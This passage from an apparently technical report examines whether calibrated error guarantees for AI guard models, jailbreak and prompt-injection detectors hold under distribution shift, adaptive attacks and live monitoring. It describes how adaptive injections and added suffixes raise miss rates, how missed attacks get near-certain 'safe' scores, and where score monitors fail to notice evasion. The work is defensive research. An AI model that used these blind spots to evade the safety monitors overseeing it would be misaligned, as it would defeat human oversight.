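The bound also applies to thresholds chosen from data, provided new inputs are independent of the calibration set. A high-probability guarantee of α becomes α + TV(P, Q) at the same confidence level, where TV is the total variation distance. Averaging over calibration sets gives the same result for a marginal guarantee, and Bista and colleagues state this marginal version for their email filters. For miss rates, P and Q are the distributions of scores on harmful inputs in the calibration data and in live traffic.

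As an example, take a threshold that blocks 1% of benign inputs. Later, 5% of benign traffic is a new kind of text, perhaps source code, that the guard always flags. The false positive rate becomes

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%.

Since 95% of benign traffic is unchanged, the total variation distance is at most 0.05. The bound therefore allows a rate of up to 6%, which is almost exactly the actual rate.

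The relative increase is largest for strict thresholds. The same source code would raise a 10% rate to 14.5%, which is 1.45 times the target, but would raise a 0.1% rate to 5.1%, about 51 times the target.

An operator can't estimate this distance from the calibration set alone, because it contains no live traffic. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same bound for prediction sets and calls it impractical to estimate the distance without knowing the densities of the two distributions. An operator with enough labelled live traffic to attempt an estimate could instead measure the false positive rate directly on that traffic.

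Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound for conformal methods. They take the list of n calibration scores followed by the new score, and swap the new score with the i-th calibration score. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the original list and the swapped one. The error rate can then exceed its target by at most

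(d₁ + … + d_n) / (n + 1).

If the data are exchangeable, swapping makes no difference and the bound is zero. If the examples are independent and each calibration score's distribution is at distance d from the new score's, each dᵢ is at most 2d − d². With d = 0.05, that is 9.75 percentage points, nearly twice the 5 points from the simpler argument. But the swapping argument also covers calibration examples that come from several sources, drift over time or depend on one another.

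Both bounds depend only on the scores the guard model gives to prompts. Live prompts can be very different from the calibration prompts and still have the same score distribution, and then the false positive rate doesn't change. Barber and colleagues point out that reducing each example to one number often makes the distance between the calibration and live distributions considerably smaller.

Total variation can still exaggerate the danger because it compares probabilities over every possible set of scores. If live scores are rounded to three decimals and calibration scores are not, the distance can be 1, its maximum. But the share of scores above a threshold hardly changes unless many lie within 0.0005 of it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance avoids this problem by comparing only the shares above each threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in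 which the allowance for total variation approaches 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, prediction intervals in the same example can still have 90% coverage in large samples.

None of these distances predicts whether the error rate will rise or fall. If live traffic is easier for the guard than the calibration data, the guard's false positive rate falls, and the threshold is stricter than it needs to be. Barber and colleagues note that we can't know the direction in advance without further assumptions.

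### Evidence from guards and jailbreak detectors

*Beyond AUROC* most directly tests the move from curated prompts to those of real users. It covers four detectors that read a chatbot's internal states or gradients, plus a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. None is a guard model in this report's sense. For each of four chatbots, the researchers set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They applied these thresholds to 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, both collected from real users.

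The table gives the false positive rates on ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 cases, and also in 19 of 20 on WildChat. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push a rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher.

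The researchers tested two other explanations. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower false positive rate than the Dolly threshold did, so the size of the calibration set wasn't the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Some of the remaining false positives may still be harmful prompts, because WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic process.

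Part of the problem for MTK and the linear probe is that both were built using Dolly prompts. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, 300 of which come from Dolly, and the probe was trained on the same references. The calibration prompts were not among those references, but their similar style gave them lower scores than real users' prompts, so the threshold was set too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter uses no reference prompts and also exceeded the target for every chatbot.

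The low thresholds also made detection look better than it was. On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families with the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% with a threshold from ToxicChat, which gave a false positive rate of 5.4%. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

HiddenDetect on Mistral was the only combination to stay within the target on both sets, with rates of 2.6% and 1.6%, but it caught only 3.7% of attacks. Real users' prompts apparently scored lower than Dolly prompts here, so the threshold was higher than necessary. Recalibrating on ToxicChat raised detection to 9.4%.

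New formats can also make guard models less well calibrated. *UniGuard* tested the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on eight benchmarks of ordinary prompts and responses, where its ECE was between 2.1% and 9.3%. On three benchmarks with agent logs or custom policies, its ECE was between 39.5% and 49.2%. Llama Guard 3 8B did little better on those three, with an ECE between 32.3% and 41.3%. Two of the three also require the guard to apply a policy supplied with the input, so a change in what the label means may explain some of the error.

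*UniGuard* also fine-tunes the small Qwen3Guard on prompts, responses, conversations and synthetic agent logs, with and without a term that penalises miscalibrated confidence. The table compares these versions on the new benchmarks, using the earlier cutoff test, in which the guard had to handle at least 80% of the development examples itself. F1 covers only the inputs that the guard handled.

| Benchmark | Without calibration: handled | F1 | With calibration: handled | F1 |
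|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 0.88 | 73.3% | 0.75 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 0.80 | 78.4% | 0.67 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 0.85 | 75.9% | 0.82 |

The version without calibration passed most inputs to a human or a larger model, but was more accurate on the ones it kept. Passing on so many would have cost the operator money and taken up reviewers' time, but would not have made the automatic decisions worse. The calibrated version came much closer to handling 80% of inputs itself. Its F1 was lower, as expected, since it also handled harder cases. The results don't show which version would be more accurate if both handled the same share.

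An operator can't add a calibration term to a frozen guard's training. A temperature fitted on the familiar formats reduced average ECE on the new benchmarks from 30.0% to 18.5%. But if the operator reset the cutoff to match, the guard would handle the same inputs as before.

A detector may still separate malicious queries from clean ones after a change in traffic makes its threshold unsuitable. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It flags queries with an unusually low acceptance rate, a measure of agreement that is higher for structured tasks than for open-ended summaries. A threshold set on structured tasks could therefore flag ordinary summaries. But within each of three datasets, the detector ranked queries with a trigger below clean ones almost perfectly, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.965 to 1.000. Shire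 and Kim also found good ranking but misplaced thresholds when the model changed instead of the traffic.

### Evidence from other classifiers

In Xiao's main experiment, the classifier flags an email agent's reply if its text overlaps heavily with emails the agent has retrieved. It is meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents, but it measures only textual similarity and isn't a language model. Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and set each model's threshold just above its fourth-highest score. This allowed up to three false alarms per model on those replies, but the highest scores were tied, so there were none.

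Xiao then tested the thresholds on another 192 legitimate replies per model, using new request templates and new formats for the source emails. The classifier flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). In an earlier run, where calibration and test replies shared templates, it flagged none. The main experiment changed templates and source formats together, so it can't show which change caused the false alarms.

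Luna's 15 false alarms are weaker evidence than they look. Each template produced eight replies, so all 15 could have come from two templates, and a random split of the 48 templates would put the two highest-scoring ones in the test set about a quarter of the time. Sol's 69 false alarms must have come from at least nine templates, and a random split would put the nine highest-scoring ones in the test set less than once in 1,000 tries.

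A good threshold was hard to find for this task because half the legitimate requests asked the agent to quote an email or reuse a template, so the user wanted heavy overlap. At the default threshold, the classifier caught 11 of 19 Luna replies that passed a malicious instruction on to later agents, but at the calibrated threshold it caught only one and still raised too many false alarms on the new templates.

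Bista and colleagues found much smaller changes when they calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on another, using Enron's business emails and the public SpamAssassin collection. The target false positive rate was 1%.

| Classifier | Test emails | Calibrated on the same source | Calibrated on the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SpamAssassin | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SpamAssassin | 0.6% | 0.6% |
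| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enron | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | SpamAssassin | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Enron | 0.1% | 1.7% |

BERT's 2.1% is about 17 of 801 emails, whereas a 1% rate would be about eight. Claude's rates were the same whichever source Bista and colleagues used for calibration. With only 11 possible scores, both sources probably led to the same threshold.

Coarse scores also explain GPT-4o's results. Calibrating on SpamAssassin apparently put the threshold one step lower than calibrating on Enron did. That lower threshold blocked 0.8% of legitimate emails on SpamAssassin, which was acceptable, but 1.7% on Enron. When scores are coarse, a small shift in the data can therefore have no visible effect or cause a sudden jump in the share of legitimate emails blocked.

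The texts were different enough that a simple word-based classifier identified an email's source with 97.7% accuracy across the whole collection, yet the false positive rates moved by less than two percentage points. This fits the theory that differences in scores matter rather than differences in text. The test was also fairly easy for BERT, because its developers had fine-tuned it on a mixture of the same collections.

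### Separating shift from loose bounds

A threshold can fail on new data because it lacks a safety margin, not only because the data has shifted. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) separates these causes by running the same rules on random and grouped splits of the same data. The paper studies detectors of machine faults and AI-generated images, along with simulated detectors, but not guards. Each system accepts inputs with low risk scores, and with 90% confidence, the certificate limits the error rate among accepted inputs.

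Their controlled experiment used six simulated groups that differed in how common errors were, how well the scores distinguished errors, and how high the scores were overall. The random split included all six groups in both the calibration and test data, while the grouped split used three groups for calibration and the other three for testing. The table shows how often a threshold certified with the Clopper–Pearson bound exceeded its limit over 100 repetitions.

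| Limit on errors among accepted inputs | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% |

The certificate allows failures in up to 10% of repetitions. The rule failed far less often than that on random splits, so its excess failures on grouped splits must come from the change of groups. An uncertified threshold that merely met the 10% limit on the calibration data exceeded it on test data in 49% of repetitions, on both random and grouped splits. An operator who tested only that threshold on new groups might blame a shift for failures that would have happened anyway.

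Zhou and Wang also tried a looser bound, Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin depends only on the number of examples and the confidence level. To certify a 10% limit while correcting for 200 possible thresholds, it needs at least 380 accepted examples with no errors, compared with 73 for Clopper–Pearson. With 200 calibration examples, it can't certify that limit even for a perfect detector, so the system accepts nothing.

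Some of the damage in the grouped splits might not apply to a guard's false positive rate. The share of accepted inputs that are errors depends on how common errors are, which differed between groups. A certificate for false positives would still hold if only that frequency changed, but not if the scores changed too.

With real images, failures depended on which image generators were missing from the calibration data. At one certified threshold, the system accepted 0% to 2% of fakes from the two easiest generators and 23% to 30% from two of the difficult ones. In 100 grouped splits with a 20% limit, certification never failed when the test set had at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of splits with two of them and in every split with all three. Similarly, in one version of the machine-sound test with a 40% limit, the threshold failed in 63% of splits that held out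 valves and in none of the others.

Zhou and Wang tried calibrating each known group separately and using the strictest of the resulting thresholds. In the simulation with a 10% limit, this cut failures from 27% to 1%, but the share of inputs accepted fell from 62% to 2%. The method also gives no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration data.

### Why some thresholds transfer

The total variation bound also implies that the distance between two score distributions is at least the change in false positive rate at any fixed threshold. BERT's Enron threshold blocked 0.6% of legitimate Enron emails and 2.1% of SpamAssassin's, so the distance is at least 1.5 percentage points. If GradSafe's threshold for Mistral blocked about 5% of new Dolly prompts, its 30.4% false positive rate on ToxicChat implies a distance of at least 25 points.

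Such differences arise partly from what each detector measures. MTK measures how far a prompt departs from the patterns in a set of benign reference prompts, and the perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is, so unfamiliar but harmless prompts are likely to raise both scores. Xiao's classifier responds to copying, so a legitimate task that involves more copying also raises its score. A classifier trained on varied benign text should be less likely to treat text from a new source as suspicious, although the email results are too limited to establish this.

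The effect of a shift also depends on how many inputs score near the threshold. If many benign inputs do, a small shift in their scores can change the error rate a lot. The same can happen with attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, MTK caught 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks on Llama 2 at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A slight shift in those jailbreaks' scores could therefore change most of their verdicts, even if no one was trying to evade the detector.

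An operator can look for weak points before launch by repeating Zhou and Wang's comparison. Using labelled data from several sources, the operator calibrates on all but one source, tests on the one left out, and then repeats the calibration with a random split of the same size. If the threshold fails on the left-out source but holds on the random split, that source needs to be in the calibration set. This comparison can't show how the guard will perform on data from a source the operator has never sampled.

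An operator can allow for a small shift by certifying a lower false positive rate than the one promised. An operator who promises 1% but certifies 0.5% can tolerate a total variation distance of half a percentage point. That would cover a new kind of input that the guard always flags and that makes up 1 in 200 benign inputs. With no observed false positives and 95% confidence, certifying 0.5% takes 598 benign examples, compared with 299 for 1%. But no practical margin would have covered the shift from Dolly to ToxicChat, where most of the thresholds overshot by more than seven percentage points. For changes that large, the operator needs calibration data from live traffic, or a method that corrects the threshold while the guard is running.

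## Does the guarantee hold against people who try to evade the guard?

Evasion differs from the shifts in the previous section because attackers choose their inputs in response to the guard. Suppose an operator collects 1,000 known attack prompts and the guard misses ten of them, a miss rate of 1%. Attackers who find out which ten get through will stop using the other 990. The live miss rate then approaches 100%, although the guard still gives every prompt the same verdict as before. Past attacks are therefore not a random sample of future ones, however many the operator collects.

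### Why the two guarantees fare differently

A bound on false positives can hold even when people try to evade the guard, because the proof of the split-conformal rule compares benign scores only with other benign scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies how to detect outliers using a reference set of normal data. In this setting, only the normal test data must be exchangeable with the reference set, according to *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026). Each outlier can come from a different, arbitrary distribution, so new attacks don't weaken the bound.

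*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states more exactly that exchangeability must hold given the outliers. For a guard, this means that attackers' inputs must not affect which benign inputs arrive or how the guard scores them. If a frozen guard scores each input separately, attackers' inputs cannot affect the scores of benign ones.

The operator also has to keep attacks out of the benign calibration set. Shire and Kim's contamination experiment showed that high-scoring attacks in that set raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) warns that outliers with unusually low scores can lower the threshold and push the false positive rate above its target.

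A bound on missed attacks requires future attacks to be exchangeable with past ones, so it is not guaranteed to hold when attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark of time-stamped prompts from a ten-month period, documents how jailbreaks change. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) tested a small classifier, trained on plain prompts, that sorts prompts into one safe and 13 harmful categories. Its accuracy was 78.5% on plain prompts and 59.1% on adversarial rewrites. The rewrites came from a public dataset, so they weren't tailored to this classifier.

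Attacks that adapt to a defence can succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers defences against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads, such as an email. With one small model, the most effective fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged over defences, and the most effective adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that were known to be vulnerable.

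### How much an attacker can add to the risk

Ray extends the guarantee for agents' runs to attackers who can change what the judge sees. The attacker can alter the text that accompanies a proposed action, but not the action itself or whether it breaks the policy. As before, H is the maximum number of steps in a run, and δ is the acceptable probability of at least one missed violation per run, which calibration splits into a miss rate of at most δ/H per step. The bound adds two quantities:

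- ρ is the attacker's budget, meaning the largest change they can make, such as adding 16 tokens.
- η̄ is the largest increase in miss probability that any change within the budget can cause, at any threshold.

With an attacker,

P(at least one violation gets through) ≤ min(1, δ + H × η̄).

With an attacker, the upper bound on the miss probability at each step rises from δ/H to δ/H + η̄. By the union bound, the probability of a miss anywhere in the H steps is then at most δ + Hη̄, and this guarantee is still marginal.

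A run of H = 10 steps with a target of δ = 5% allows a miss rate of 0.5% per step. If an attacker can add two percentage points to that rate, it rises to 2.5% and the bound for the run rises to 25%. If all ten actions are violations and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%, which is close to the bound. If the attacker can add ten points, the bound, δ + H × η̄, is 105% and no longer rules anything out.

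Apart from the permitted changes, live violations must be exchangeable with the calibration violations. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds the budget or gets the agent to attempt a new kind of forbidden action.

### Calibrating to a stricter target

The operator can restore the original guarantee by subtracting the attacker's contribution in advance. Instead of δ/H, the operator calibrates each step to

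δ/H − η̄.

An attacker can then raise the miss rate to at most δ/H, and the risk for the whole run stays within δ. This works only if the operator has a verified upper bound on η̄ that is smaller than δ/H, which in the example means below half a percentage point.

The stricter target also blocks more harmless actions. The table continues the example of Ray's simulated judge. The last column is calculated from the judge's two bell curves and leaves out the extra caution that a small calibration set would add.

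| η̄, in percentage points | Target per step | Harmful examples needed to avoid blocking everything | Compliant actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 199 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 333 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 999 | 72% |
| 0.5 or more | none | – | 100% |

The repair raises the blocked share less when the judge is better. If violations scored four standard deviations above compliant actions on average, instead of 2.5, the blocked share would rise from 8% in the first row to 18% in the third.

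### What a test of rewrites can prove

Ray added the same 16 tokens to each of 35 forbidden instructions and tested 11 judges at a threshold of 0.5. For eight judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B, for example, missed 23% of the original instructions and 80% of the altered ones. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive, and two of them missed fewer altered instructions than original ones.

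Since η̄ is the largest possible increase, a successful test puts a lower limit on it. Ray's confidence intervals put the increase at 2.7 points or more for each of the eight judges, over five times the 0.5 points available in the example. This rules out the repair for those judges if the attacker's budget includes this addition. Ray concludes more narrowly that the test reveals a weakness at one threshold. A much lower threshold might still catch the altered instructions.

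Testing a finite list of rewrites cannot establish the upper limit that the repair needs. Suppose an operator tests 20 fixed rewrites of each of 299 harmful prompts, and the guard catches every version. If a prompt counts as missed when any of its versions gets through, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate is 1% with 95% confidence. This bound covers an attacker who knows the list and picks the best rewrite for each prompt, but not an attacker who uses a rewrite outside the list.

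The same limitation applies to *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which tested safeguards for agents' tool calls against an attacker who selected the least detectable successful injection from unseen families. A safeguard with a single fixed threshold had violation rates of 3.6% to 6.5%, above its 2% limit. Calibrating each field of a tool call separately gave a rate of 0.0%. This is encouraging for the attacks tested, but it doesn't bound how often other attacks would succeed.

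An upper limit on the miss rate under attack requires a proof that covers every change the attacker is allowed to make. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) provides one for text added to a prompt, up to a fixed length. The system runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt, so the miss rate under attack can't exceed the filter's miss rate on unaltered prompts. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts, which limits misses on that set to 8% for any such addition. The proof doesn't cover rewording, and checking several versions gives the filter more chances to flag a benign prompt by mistake.

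Some methods prove a limit on how far an attack can move a score, as *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) does for classifiers other than guards. If no permitted change could lower a guard's log-odds by more than 2, the operator could lower the threshold by 2, and every input the guard used to block would stay blocked even after such a change. The drawback is that the system would also block benign inputs that score between the new and old thresholds. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) makes a similar criticism of an earlier method, whose safety margin grows with the size of the permitted change.

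Other certificates depend partly on sampled attacks. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt to disrupt jailbreaks. Its certificate assumes that altering enough characters stops the attack with probability at least 1 − ε, and that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. The operator estimates ε from validation data, so a new kind of attack can make the estimate wrong.

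Formal checks can also show where a guarantee fails. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) defines harmful regions in a classifier's internal representations and checks whether the classifier flags every point inside them. Every classifier it tested missed some points, including one built on Llama-3.1-8B. These points may not correspond to any text a person could write, so the gaps don't translate directly into a miss rate. Ray lists how to verify η̄ from data as an open problem for rewrites that keep a text's meaning.

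### Misses with near-certain scores

An operator who can't bound the miss rate can send uncertain inputs to a stronger check. This works only if the attacks the guard misses get uncertain scores. Biswas (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* with three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. These are small classifiers, not guard models, but Biswas also prompted a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect injections.

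Biswas set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate on 399 benign prompts and left it unchanged. The test attacks were 263 direct injections, 396 jailbreak prompts and 210 injections hidden in emails or tables. Of the hidden injections, 60 added scams or misinformation, and the other 150 hijacked the model's task without adding harmful content. The table shows miss rates.

| Detector | Direct | Hidden, harmful content | Hidden, hijacking | Jailbreaks |
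|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 53% | 22% | 69% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 84% | 90% | 97% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31% | 47% | 81% | 8% |

The thresholds for the three small detectors were already very low, between 0.004 and 0.028. The cutoff of 0.5 that *RAISED* (2026) used for the larger Prompt Guard would miss at least as many of these attacks.

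To measure how confident the detectors were in their misses, Biswas defines severity as

S = average of (1 − p) over all missed attacks,

where p is the detector's score. Missed attacks with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would give a severity of 0.98. In every test with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00, however high or low the miss rate was. Ordinary ECE can hide this. For the larger Prompt Guard, it was 6% on the set with hidden harmful content, where most documents were benign, but 91% on the attacks alone.

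Severity is high partly because of how it is defined, as Biswas acknowledges. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.004 forces severity above 0.996. The average scores of missed attacks are more informative, and they ranged from about 0.001 to 0.010 across the three small detectors. Any system that treats scores as probabilities would interpret these as confident "safe" verdicts.

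Many of the attacks that the guards missed also worked. Biswas ran the hidden injections on two small language models, and 41% to 43% succeeded. For ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard, missed attacks succeeded about as often as detected ones.

These attacks came from public datasets, so they show how the detectors handle unfamiliar attacks, not deliberate evasion. In a separate test, Biswas adapted 91 injections to each of two detectors. The miss rate rose from 59% to 99% for the larger Prompt Guard and from 65% to 87% for ProtectAI-v2. But adapting the injections made them less effective. On one target model, 38% of the originals succeeded, compared with 15% to 20% of the adapted ones.

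A policy of escalating only uncertain inputs misses attacks that receive very low scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses cascades that reserve classifiers requiring more compute for ambiguous cases. In an example from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a toxicity classifier has a threshold of 0.15, and with a margin of 0.05 the system escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20. An attack with a score of 0.002 would pass without a second check. A margin of 0.15 would extend the band to zero and include that attack, but the system would then send most inputs to the stage that requires more compute.

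Lowering the blocking threshold helps only if the detector still ranks attacks above benign inputs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored a random hijacking attack above a random benign document 91% of the time. It blocked only 0.1% of benign documents, so its threshold could be lowered without exceeding the 1% limit.

The three small detectors ranked hijacking attacks little better than chance, scoring between 42% and 63%. At their original thresholds, they also blocked 3% to 40% of the benign documents. When Biswas reset the thresholds to block 1% of those documents, the detectors missed 96% to 100% of hijacking attacks.

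## Can the guarantee be restored while the guard is running?

An operator can often restore part of a lost guarantee after launch, depending on what information is available. Scores are free and immediate, and they can show that traffic has changed. For some kinds of change, the operator can then reweight the old calibration data. The operator needs labels to tell whether the guard is making more mistakes, but labels arrive late, cost money and are missing for most of the requests the guard lets through.

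### Watching the scores

The sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the guard's latest scores with a reference sample from normal operation. For any score x, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share among the latest scores. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over all x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 90 of 100 reference scores are at most 0.1 but only 65 of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.25. Each new score replaces the oldest one in the window, and the software raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit.

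The software repeats the KS test after every input, so the usual limit for a single test would cause many false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) sets the limit by simulation instead. It runs the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, records the highest D in each, and uses the 97th percentile of those values as the limit.

Leong tested the monitor on two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and on two much smaller classifiers built on the DeBERTa language model. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful requests inside long texts, public jailbreaks, and prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier. Running every combination with 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 tests.

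The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of them, meaning it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream without a shift. It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so all the failures were false alarms. The average delay was 39.7 inputs with a window of 100 scores. The table gives average delays over both window sizes for four of the shifts.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
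|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation (DeBERTa) | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

The fifth shift was meant to test harmful requests inside long texts, but it mostly didn't, because the software cut every text to 1,000 characters and left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples.

All these delays are for an extreme change, from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. After 40 inputs, 40% of a 100-score window already came from the new source. In a simulation where a constant share of scores was shifted, the KS test needed that share to be 20% to detect the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, did so at 4% but took about 930 inputs. Its reliability is uncertain, though, because two runs on mixed harmless traffic gave different results,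 one with a false alarm rate near 100%.

Mixed traffic also raised the KS test's false alarm rate. When Leong ran the DeBERTa monitor on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting a new limit using similarly mixed prompts reduced it to 2.6%. In the main experiment, false alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% per stream of 500 harmless inputs. Even at 2%, a service with 100,000 requests a day, or 200 such streams, would get about four false alarms daily.

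### Why changed scores don't show that errors have risen

Suppose a guard blocks inputs that score above 0.9, and harmless inputs that used to score 0.01 now score 0.05. D could be close to 1, its maximum, even though the guard blocks the same share of harmless inputs as before.

A monitor can also miss a change that raises the error rate. In the earlier example, new source code raised the false positive rate from 1% to 5.95%, although the true distance between the old and new benign scores was at most 0.05. In one of Leong's tests, the alarm limit was 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500, so a similar monitor would probably miss the change. A new policy might leave the scores unchanged, and then the monitor couldn't detect it.

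Attacks that successfully evade a guard are especially hard to detect from its scores, because they score like harmless text. Leong streamed 22 attack prompts with suffixes that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3 gave the same prompts much higher scores than harmless ones, and its monitor detected the change in 14 of 40 runs. In a separate test, comparing the two models' scores flagged 37 of 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe. An operator with two guards can therefore learn more from their disagreements than from either guard's scores alone.

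Unlabelled traffic can still put an upper limit on the false positive rate. If the system blocks a share B of all traffic and a share π is harmful, then even if every blocked request is benign,

false positive rate ≤ B / (1 − π).

A system that blocks 1% of its traffic, of which at most 5% is harmful, has a false positive rate of at most 1.05%. To calculate this limit, the operator needs a recent sample large enough to measure the block rate, but doesn't need to label it. The block rate doesn't provide a comparable limit on misses, because missed attacks and harmless requests both count as allowed traffic.

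### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the mix of texts has changed, the old labels are still correct and the operator can reuse them. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives each calibration example a weight equal to its density ratio:

w(x) = p_live(x) / p_cal(x)

For a bound on false positives, the ratio shows how much more common a benign text x is in live traffic than in the calibration data. The threshold for a new input x is the smallest calibration score t for which

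(total weight of examples scoring at most t) / (total weight of all examples + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

With equal weights, this is the split-conformal rule.

Suppose the calibration set contains 900 benign prompts in ordinary prose and 100 containing source code, while live benign traffic is half prose and half code. Each prose prompt has a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and each code prompt 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Suppose the ten highest scores all belong to code prompts. For a 1% target, the ordinary rule leaves nine of them above the threshold and would block about 10% of new code prompts, or 5% of live benign traffic. The weighted rule leaves only one above the threshold and would block about 2% of new code prompts, or 1% of live benign traffic.

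The effective sample size shows how much information remains after weighting:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the example, this is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. The 1,000 examples give about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, because the threshold now depends heavily on 100 code prompts.

Operators usually have to estimate the density ratio. They can train a second classifier to distinguish calibration data from live traffic, then convert its predicted odds into weights. Live traffic contains both harmful and benign inputs, so the comparison needs calibration data from both classes. The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct, and weighting cannot correct for kinds of text missing from the calibration set.

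This estimate failed for three of Leong's four classifiers. Llama Guard 3's internal representation of a prompt has 4,096 dimensions, and Leong used only 300 calibration examples. The second classifier separated old and new data perfectly and gave every calibration example the lowest permitted weight, 0.1. Equal weights are the same as no weighting, so the method had almost no effect. The effective sample size was 300, its maximum, which would normally look reassuring. An operator should also check how many weights are at their limits.

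Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights brought coverage on the public jailbreaks close to the 90% target. Coverage, the share of inputs whose correct label was among those the method kept, rose by 33 percentage points to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and by 20.5 points to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models.

These gains are weak evidence that reweighting would restore a guard's error rates. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the shifted ones were labelled harmful, so the calibration examples gave no information about how the guard scores harmful text. A method can also raise coverage by keeping both labels, which leaves undecided whether the text is harmful, and Leong did not measure how often this happened. The compression test covered one type of shift. The current version of the paper also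 makes 19 corrections to the previous one, including two fixes to the detectors' code.

Weights are much easier to calculate when only the share of each class changes. When Priye and colleagues raised the out-of-scope share in their request-sorting system from 6.25% to 30%, each out-of-scope example needed a weight of 0.30 / 0.0625 = 4.8, and each in-scope example needed 0.70 / 0.9375 ≈ 0.75.

| Method | Precision | Share of requests answered |
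|---|---|---|
| Exact class shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |

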